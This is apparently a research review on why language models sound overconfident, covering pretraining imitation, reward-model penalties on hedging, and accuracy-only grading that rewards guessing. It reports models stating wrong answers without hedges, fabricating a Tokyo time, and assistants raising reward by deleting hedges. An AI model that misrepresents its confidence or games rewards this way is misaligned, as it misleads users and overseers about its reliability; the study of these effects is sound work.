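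Numbers in prompts had a similar effect. GPT-3 answered 57% of the questions in one trivia set correctly after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". Its accuracy usually peaked with figures between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto read 100 uses of "100%" in the Stack Exchange posts and found that 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", while only three expressed complete certainty. A model trained on such text would probably not learn to associate "100%" with correct answers.

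Later models also respond unevenly to certainty words. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to a true statement and to false alternatives, then inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into each statement, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan". "Possibly" tended to reduce overconfidence, as its meaning would suggest, but "certainly" also reduced it in two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. Phrases with numbers, such as "I'm 0% confident that", had weaker and more variable effects, perhaps because people rarely write them.

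### Where confidence ratings come from

A confidence rating is also generated text, so the frequency of numbers in ordinary writing may influence it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) compared public datasets of several kinds of writing and found that 100 was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people claiming to be absolutely certain. The number 50 was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. In a sample of pretraining text, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found that percentages clustered at 50, 95 and 100. Some of these uses, such as "100% organic" or "95% confidence interval", have nothing to do with belief, but they all make certain numbers more likely to follow certain words.

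Frequencies show only that such an influence is possible. To trace ratings to particular documents, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses models whose training data is public, mainly the OLMo family. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was right. A keyword search of the training data retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. The first ten are about the question's topic, while the second ten mostly contain generic talk of confidence.

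The researchers then estimated how much each document had influenced the rating. For any piece of text, they can compute a gradient, which describes how training on that text would change the model. If the gradient for a document points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the model's full exchange, including its rating, then training on the document would have made that exchange more likely. For each question they compared every topical document with every generic one, 100 pairs in all, and computed

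$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the topical document has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the generic document has more influence}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that generic talk of confidence had the greater influence more often.

| Model after post-training | Ratio | Share of pairs won by topical documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

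Xia and colleagues take the result for OLMo2-13B as a sign that the model may imitate expressions of certainty instead of basing them on relevant content. The two smaller models showed the opposite result, and the OLMo2-13B result depends on how the influence scores are summarised. When the researchers averaged the scores in each set instead of counting wins, the topical documents scored higher.

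The method may also measure something broader than the source of a rating. When the researchers left the rating out of the calculation and kept only the question, the answer and the request for a probability, the ratios were almost the same, at 0.75, 1.17 and 1.41. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratios barely depend on the rating, even though the ratios are meant to explain where it comes from. A ratio above 1 also would not show that a rating reflects knowledge, because a document can share many words with a question about Alcatraz without containing the answer. The study offers a way to investigate where ratings come from, but so far it is weak evidence that they come from imitation.

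### Calibrated answers in plain wording

Base models can learn assertive wording from text and still have information about their own uncertainty. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found such information in the spread of a model's answers. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They counted the model as right if that group's answer matched the correct one.

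The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single phrase or a full sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

According to the researchers, the argument that pretraining pushes token probabilities towards true frequencies also applies to whole answers. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss with a simple adjustment that takes some probability away from every phrasing of its preferred answer to those questions. Pretraining tends to find adjustments that are easy for the network to learn, so a trained base model should have few errors of this kind left.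 The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and they support this assumption with experiments and partial theoretical results.

The network can make the adjustment only if it has some estimate, before it writes the first word, of how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, the models whose spread was easier to predict were also better calibrated. Base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before doing the working. They were underconfident. On many problems the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only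 a modest share of the 50 replies.

In the Tanzania example, the model may therefore have an estimate of its 60/40 split when it could write "I think". Pretraining rewards the model for using that estimate to set how often it names each city, because the training text contains the right city. The model is rewarded for using the estimate to choose a hedge only to the extent that human authors hedged on the same questions.

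A base model's probabilities can be close to its accuracy when researchers combine many replies or phrasings, but too high when they rely on one sentence. Kissling and colleagues compared the probabilities of complete sentences that differed only in the candidate answer, rather than sampling free answers. With one phrasing of each statement, the models were overconfident. Averaging over five phrasings helped considerably, because disagreement between phrasings lowered the confidence score. The calibration error fell from 0.154 to 0.024 for OPT-6.7B, an open base model, and from 0.113 to 0.032 for the base version of Gemma 2B. Small models in this study were usually worse calibrated than large ones, even after averaging.

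### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning could strengthen the plain style through the same mechanism. A person who writes a demonstration usually knows the answer or looks it up before stating it, and the developer trains the model to reproduce that text using the same loss as in pretraining. This teaches the model to state facts it already knows. When the model doesn't know the fact, it may memorise it, but it can also lower its loss by learning to answer such questions with a specific name or date in an assured sentence. That habit produces assertive errors on new questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

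Conversely, if a writer honestly answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the demonstration trains the model to withhold knowledge it has. In both cases, the demonstration reflects what the writer knew. To teach a model to express its own uncertainty, a developer would need demonstrations that depend on what that model knows.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto tried a small version of this with GPT-3, using examples in the prompt instead of further training. They wrote about 50 examples in which a hedge followed the answer only if GPT-3 assigned the correct answer a low probability. In a separate version, a strengthener followed the answer only if that probability was high. They then had GPT-3 answer new trivia questions in the same format.

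| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy with the marker | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge when probability is low | 74% | 83% |
| Strengthener when probability is high | 80% | 79% |

GPT-3 learned to hedge answers that were somewhat more likely to be wrong, but its use of strengtheners was almost unrelated to accuracy. Its probabilities were still more concentrated on a few options when it used a strengthener and more spread out when it used a hedge. The test used only 100 questions and an old model, and prompt examples are a weaker form of teaching than fine-tuning. Even so, the result suggests that matching demonstrations to the model's knowledge can loosely connect some wording to internal confidence.

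There is less evidence that ordinary demonstrations cause overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on demonstrations, and one that had also undergone preference training. The version trained only on demonstrations stayed better calibrated over meanings than the preference-trained one. This fits their theory, since fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining. But their test measures the spread of 50 replies, not how sure each one sounds, so a model could pass it while stating every answer without hedging.

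A more direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on demonstrations with identical wording, using facts the model already knows for one copy and facts it doesn't know for the other. If the explanation is right, the second copy should assert more wrong answers to new questions.

### Why base models hedge more than they strengthen

The way base models express certainty is evidence against this explanation. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and strengtheners in replies from three related OpenAI models and from Llama 2 models before and after post-training. The base models used more hedges than strengtheners, and so did the OpenAI model with supervised fine-tuning. Only the models with preference training used more strengtheners than hedges. If written text or demonstrations had taught the models to say "I'm sure", the preference for strengtheners should have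 appeared before preference training.

The base models prefer hedges to strengtheners, as expected from the Stack Exchange answers, where hedges are also more common. This does not show that base models sound doubtful overall, because the comparison leaves out plain statements. If a model gave 95 plain answers, four hedged ones and one with a strengthener, it would count as preferring hedges, but readers would still take nearly all of its answers as confident. Imitation of written text can therefore explain plain wrong answers, but not a shift from "I think" to "I'm confident" after preference training.

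Pretraining also explains why a model's wording is independent of its knowledge better than it explains why that wording is assertive. If every author in the training text wrote tentatively, the loss would separate wording from knowledge just as well. A model trained on that text would hedge about the capital of France as readily as about the capital of Tanzania, and its hedges would help a reader no more than the flat statements of a model trained on Wikipedia.

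## Whether raters and reward models prefer decisive answers

Imitation of written text can explain why models state wrong answers without hedging. But in the models that Zhou and colleagues compared, expressions of certainty became more common than hedges only after preference training. One explanation is that human raters prefer answers without hedges, the reward model learns to give hedged answers low scores, and further training on those scores makes the language model sound more certain.

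### From a rater's choice to an assistant's tone

A reward model gives any answer *y* a single score *r*(*y*), which the developer fits to raters' choices between pairs of answers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean each answer has a 50% chance of being the rater's choice, and a gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scored answer a 55% chance. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, train a reward model with the standard loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the rater chose. The loss doesn't depend on why the rater chose it, so if chosen answers contain fewer hedges than rejected ones, giving hedged answers lower scores can reduce the loss.

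The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the starting model. With π₀ for the starting model's probabilities and π for the new ones, the training maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the price of moving. The best possible model under this objective is

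$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π\*), which is largest when π equals π\*. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains on the rated pairs without a separate reward model but aims at the same optimum.

Because β divides the reward inside an exponential, a small preference can have a large effect. As an illustration, suppose the starting model hedges 30% of its answers, and raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, optimizing for this reward multiplies the odds of a hedge by e⁻², or about 0.13, and the share of hedged answers falls from 30% to about 5%. The table gives that share for other values.

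| Raters choosing the plain version | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 28% | 16% | 8% |
| 55% | 26% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and the reward model scores many other features of an answer, so the table shows what is possible rather than what to expect.

This kind of penalty also makes plain statements less informative. Suppose the starting model is right half the time and hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Two thirds of its plain answers are then right. If the same penalty applies to every hedge, with β at 0.1 and the 55% preference, the trained model hedges only 17% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. A hedged answer is now more likely to be wrong than before, but only 54% of the plain answers are right. The model could still have the same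 information about which answers are doubtful, but it now states most of its wrong answers without a hedge.

### What human raters chose

After preference training, six of the nine assistants that Zhou and colleagues tested used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 was closer to balance, and two of the smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges. The researchers tried to undo the shift towards strengtheners by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick less probable tokens more often. The models still favoured strengtheners at the maximum setting.

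To look for the cause, the researchers examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The datasets came from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and one is synthetic, judging by its name. They counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained each kind of marker.

| Marker | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
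| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges were about 11% rarer in the chosen texts, and strengtheners about 8% rarer. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. The raters thus disfavoured hedging, but they did not prefer the most certain-sounding answers.

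The assistants could still have come to use more strengtheners than hedges, because the optimum depends on relative scores. Suppose a starting model gives 95 plain answers, four hedged ones and one with a strengthener, and that a strengthener lowers the reward by 0.1 and a hedge by 0.3, with β at 0.1. Both markers become rarer at the optimum, but strengtheners are now nearly twice as common as hedges. If a prompt then asks the model to express its certainty, as most prompts in this study did, a plain statement is no longer suitable, and the model's preference for strengtheners over hedges becomes visible.

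The counts don't show whether raters objected to the hedges or to the answers that contained them. The nine assistants were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% of the time when they used a strengthener. If the answers were independent, a rater who ignored wording, picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise tossed a coin would choose the strengthened answer over the hedged one 60.5% of the time. That gap is wider than any in the real preference data. Answer quality could therefore explain the real gap, but the calculation doesn't show that it does, because the datasets contain other kinds of text and other errors.

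The direct comparisons also hint at some difference besides wording. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, score gaps add up, so if raters prefer plain texts to strengthened ones by about 9%, and strengthened ones to hedged ones by about 8%, they should prefer plain texts to hedged ones by about 17%. The reported figure is 9%, possibly because the three comparisons used different kinds of prompts.

Even if raters rejected hedged answers only because they were less accurate, their ratings could still make the assistant overconfident. A reward model that cannot check a fact may give hedged answers lower scores, because hedged answers in its training data were often bad. The assistant can then raise its score by deleting the hedge and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged.

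Raters also work under conditions that make it hard to see the value of a hedge. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. They saw the outcome of every round. When hedged answers were always wrong and answers expressing certainty were always right, players came to rely on 99% of the certain answers and about 1% of the hedged ones, and made the correct decision 97% of the time over the whole game. A rater comparing two answers to an unfamiliar question usually gets no such feedback, and so has little chance to learn that the hedged answer was more useful.

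### Scores for the same answer in different wording

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from that of quality by having a reward model score the same answer worded two ways. Zhou and colleagues came close to this when they used the OpenAssistant reward model to score replies to "What is the capital of X?" that consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

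The average score gap between plain openings and hedges corresponds to a 99.7% chance of choosing the plain one under the Bradley–Terry formula. The human data show only a slight preference for plain openings. However, the replies contained no answer, and a reward model may score such fragments erratically.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same model on complete answers, along with four newer reward models, one of which led a public leaderboard. They presented each answer twice, once as "The answer is …" and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

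The researchers expected a good reward model's preference between the two versions to depend on whether the answer is right. The plain version of a right answer should score at least as high as the hedged one, because it is more useful. If the answer is wrong, the hedged version should score higher because it warns the reader. Any right answer, plain or hedged, should score higher than any wrong one.

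The reward models violated the last two conditions. When the right answer contained the hedge and the wrong one did not, the models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of five reward models and four question sets, a plain wrong answer usually scored higher than a hedged right one. In 19 of the 20, a wrong answer usually scored higher without a hedge than with one. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI on one set of trivia questions.

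The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, 9.4 points, but it had little to lose. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The leaderboard model penalized hedging almost as often when it could not otherwise identify the right answer as when it could. On a broad set of exam questions, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 98.6% of the time in the first case and 99.7% in the second. This is close to the uniform penalty in the earlier example. However, the experiment used a strong hedge, and a milder one such as "probably" might draw a smaller penalty.

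Reward models show a similar bias towards high confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from a standard test of reward models and appended a confidence rating out of 10 to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the same response appeared with both ratings, a reward model and a DPO model consistently favoured the version with the high rating, whether raters had chosen or rejected the response. When the rejected response had a high rating and the chosen response a low one, the models picked the rejected response much more often than before.

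Most preference datasets contain no confidence ratings, as Leng and colleagues point out, so raters probably never rewarded "Confidence: 9" directly. The reward models must have generalized from something else they learned, perhaps the penalty on hedges or a general association between high numbers and quality.

Language models acting as raters also mark hedged answers down. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven of them score answers to job interview questions in hedged and confident versions. All seven scored the hedged versions lower on average, by amounts ranging from 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the difference may reflect content, because the two versions were closely matched but not identical. For example, only the confident account of Big-O notation, a measure of how an algorithm's running time grows, mentioned that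 it helps engineers evaluate performance.

None of these studies asked human raters to compare the same answer with and without a hedge. The raters compared answers that differed in many ways, and only reward models were tested with the answer held fixed. Reward models learn from preference data, but developers curate that data and may add choices made by other language models, so a reward model's bias can be larger than any human rater's.

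### From biased rewards to confident ratings

Leng and colleagues tested whether preference training raises the confidence ratings a model gives. They compared two 7–8 billion parameter models with versions their developers had trained further on preferences. On a set of commonsense questions, the earlier versions gave ratings across the scale, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

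The researchers then trained their own assistants with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for learning from a reward model. In one run, none of the training prompts asked for ratings. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the biased reward model also scored the ratings. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning. The last two rows show the researchers' fixes.

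| Training | ECE, commonsense | AUROC, commonsense | ECE, science | AUROC, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| PPO, no rating requests | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| PPO, some rating requests | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.096 | 0.505 |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.027 | 0.612 |
| PPO, adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.032 | 0.589 |

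Ordinary PPO did not generally make this model's ratings less calibrated. Across six sets of questions, answered with and without written reasoning, ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy usually rose. On school mathematics with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which narrows the gap between ratings and accuracy even if the ratings stay near the top of the scale. For Mistral 7B without written reasoning, ECE rose slightly on five of the six sets.

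The damage was clearer when the reward model scored the ratings themselves: AUROC in the table fell almost to chance. On an object-counting task, ECE exactly equalled the model's error rate and AUROC was 0.5, as they would be for a model that rated every answer 10 out of 10. The starting model had been nearly as confident on that task, so preference training removed the little variation remaining in its ratings.

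One of the repairs changes the reward model. The researchers took each chosen and rejected response, attached a high or a low rating to it, and trained the reward model further, so that high ratings scored better on chosen responses and low ratings scored better on rejected ones. In the other repair, the reward model stays the same. The software removes the rating *s*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, before the reward model scores the response. It then compares the score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores and sets the final reward to

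$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If a response scores one point above the average, a confidence rating of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a rating of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below, the effects reverse. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for responses that the reward model scores above average.

Both repairs tie confidence to the reward model's score for the response, not to whether the answer is true, so a convincing mistake would still get a high confidence rating. In the table, they reduced ECE well below its value before preference training, but AUROC stayed about where it had started. The repairs mainly corrected the level of the ratings and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. They did little harm to the model's general ability. On a test of multi-turn conversation, it scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, and 8.05 and 7.87 after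 the two repairs.

Fein and colleagues repaired the reward model without retraining it. They averaged its final-layer activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* of length 1. Before the model computes a score from its activations *h*, the software removes the part that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\, p$$

Hedging the right answer then changed accuracy by less than four points for every reward model, and average accuracy on a broad benchmark of response quality stayed at 70.1%. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the models now scored the hedged version of the right answer above the plain version on questions where they could not identify that answer. They still scored the plain version higher on questions where they could. The penalty on hedges had apparently masked information in the scores about where the reward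 models were likely to err.

A similar treatment of the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was less reliable. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had identified the right answer. Removing the label directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leaderboard model, so those directions can hold useful information as well as bias. They did not train an assistant on the repaired rewards, so they do not show how much its hedging would change.

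### Whether preference training is indifferent to truth

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) takes the rater explanation further, arguing that preference training makes models indifferent to truth. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who need some grasp of the truth in order to conceal it, and bullshitters, who care only about the impression their statements make. DeVilling applies Frankfurt's definition of bullshit to the training process, so his argument does not require the model to have beliefs or intentions. He argues that raters reward answers that seem helpful and complete, and that the model learns to produce that impression whether or not it has any basis for the claim.

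One of DeVilling's examples is a commercial model that gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, it apologised and agreed. DeVilling takes this as a sign that models are trained to assert by default and are honest only when prompted. But a base model imitating ordinary text might also answer such a question with a time, so the example doesn't show that raters caused the behaviour.

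Truth has some influence on the reward. When Fein and colleagues compared short right answers with wrong ones on school mathematics, the four newer reward models picked the right answer 75% to 85% of the time. The accuracy gains in Leng and colleagues' mathematics test would also be hard to explain if the reward ignored correctness. The reward models penalised both errors and expressions of doubt, and in many comparisons they penalised doubt more.

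DeVilling's distinction between calibration and humility holds despite this objection, since a model with well-calibrated internal confidence can still mislead readers by stating every answer without hedging. He proposes that developers train raters to penalise unjustified assertions. Raters would need to recognise which assertions are unjustified, and on obscure questions they may know no more than the model does.

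### Probabilities and ratings after preference training

Preference training can also make a model's answer probabilities less calibrated. Suppose a model starts with a 60/40 split between Dodoma and Dar es Salaam. If the reward for Dodoma is higher by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives Dodoma 92%. If the reward model mistakenly scores Dar es Salaam higher by the same amount, that answer gets 83%. The training concentrates probability on the answers that score well, whether the scores come from raters or from automatic checks. Pretraining instead penalises a model for moving away from the true frequencies.

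Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are a well-known early sign of this. They compare the probability GPT-4 gave each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The two matched closely before post-training and clearly less well afterwards. The plots cover post-training as a whole, so they do not isolate the effect of preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral 7B models points more narrowly to preference training, in that case DPO.

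Developers can reverse much of this loss of calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195 for a model after DPO. Temperature scaling, which flattens all the probabilities by one fitted constant, reduced it to 0.113, and further fine-tuning to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024. When the researchers trained a model only to minimise calibration error, ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy dropped to 25%, the level of random guessing.

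Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that confidence ratings were often a better guide than these damaged probabilities, which suggests that preference training does not simply push every rating to the top. They tested five preference-trained assistants on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Because most of the companies did not release token probabilities, the researchers drew ten answers to each question and took the share of the most common one as the model's probability. To get the rating, they asked for an answer and a probability in the same reply. Each cell of the table gives the ECE of the sampled probability, followed by the ECE of the rating.

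| Model | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

The ratings were better calibrated than the models' probabilities in 12 of the 15 comparisons. This counts against the idea that preference training leaves ratings useless, but the same training had probably made the probabilities worse. Tian and colleagues show that it generally reduced the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. The study has no ratings from the models before preference training, so we cannot tell whether the ratings had deteriorated too. On TruthfulQA, the ratings were still far from accurate.

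The advantage also came mostly from the level of the ratings rather than how well they ranked the answers. To measure ranking, the researchers calculated accuracy when a user kept only the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. On this measure, the sampled probabilities did better than the ratings in six of ten comparisons on the trivia and science questions.

Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, brought the model's stated confidence even closer to its accuracy. On the science questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four. Its ranking score fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.815, so its ratings were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

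## Grading that rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance

Software, as well as human raters, provides the rewards that shape a model. In much of post-training, it checks each answer against a key and awards one point or none. Developers then compare finished models on benchmarks that score answers the same way. Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading keeps models guessing when they should say "I don't know". They compare a model to an exam student who writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn" because only a specific date can earn the mark.

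### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key.

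A penalty for errors changes the calculation. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen probability *t*, the grader subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and still gives 0 for abstaining. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, which doesn't fit the rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, give 3.)

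| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains does better when it is harsh and a model that often guesses does better when it is mild, so no fallible model is best in both cases. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best in both by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold the penalty sets. They call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can test for it by checking how a model's errors and abstentions change as the threshold rises, so the model doesn't have to state a confidence.

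### Accuracy scores and penalties in practice

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real user requests out of 10. Its rubric suggests 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer could outscore an honest "I don't know".

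"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that one more test for hallucinations would not outweigh the many benchmarks that count only right answers. If a model opens too many replies with "Certainly", developers can measure the habit and remove it without hurting the model's performance elsewhere. But removing guesses lowers the model's score on every one of those benchmarks.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* illustrates this with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the first two rows of the table, the prompt included nothing about scoring. In the last two, the models were told that only right answers counted and asked for a best guess.

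| Model and prompt | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

With the scoring unstated, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. With a one-point penalty per error, o4-mini would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

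GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it was likely to get wrong. By default, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When asked to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its overall accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right.

The comparison also limits the argument, because it shows that a developer can resist the pressure accuracy scores create. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, when the popular leaderboards still rewarded guessing, yet GPT-5-mini abstained far more by default. The review of benchmarks shows that the incentive to guess exists, but does not measure how much of any model's guessing it caused.

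Then, in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models to see whether accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at penalty 1, not stated | Score at penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
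| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty raised all four models' scores even without the safeguard, which means the models adjusted their guessing to the penalty. But they did not adjust enough, because at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had refused every question.

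According to Live in the Future, a secondary source, a later model also combined high accuracy with frequent guessing. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reportedly set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, with a hallucination rate near 90%. Both figures can be true only if the hallucination rate counts just the questions the model didn't answer correctly. On that reading, it answered more than a third of all questions wrongly and abstained on about one in twenty.

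### From guessing to sounding certain

Right-or-wrong grading rewards giving an answer, but not sounding sure of it. A grader that checks only for the right city gives one point to both "I think it's Dodoma" and "It's Dodoma". Human preference data contain at least a slight penalty for hedging, but this grading has none. Under the formula for the best model in preference training, two wordings with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had at the start. Kalai and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to the decision of what to say, and leave hedged wording to future evaluations.

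Grading that rewards guessing can produce many more assertive errors without changing a model's tone. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 questions and hedges one in ten of its answers. If the reward for guessing removes the abstentions, but the model keeps the plain style it learned from written text and hedges at the same rate, it gives 60 more answers, 54 of them without a hedge. Most of those 54 will be wrong if the model had good reason to abstain.

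Grading that rewards guesses needs some further mechanism to make wording more assertive as well, and a strict answer check is one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions where the answer had to match the key exactly. Under such a check, "I think Dodoma" in the answer field would earn no credit even if the key was "Dodoma". The model could still hedge in the text around that field, but would gain nothing by it.

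"I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but" probably depend on some of the same features inside the network, so training that makes the first phrase rarer could make the second rarer too. Wording can also drift when nothing in training keeps the model near its starting point. Damani and colleagues left out the KL term that does this, as other recent work on reasoning models has done. None of these experiments isolates either mechanism.

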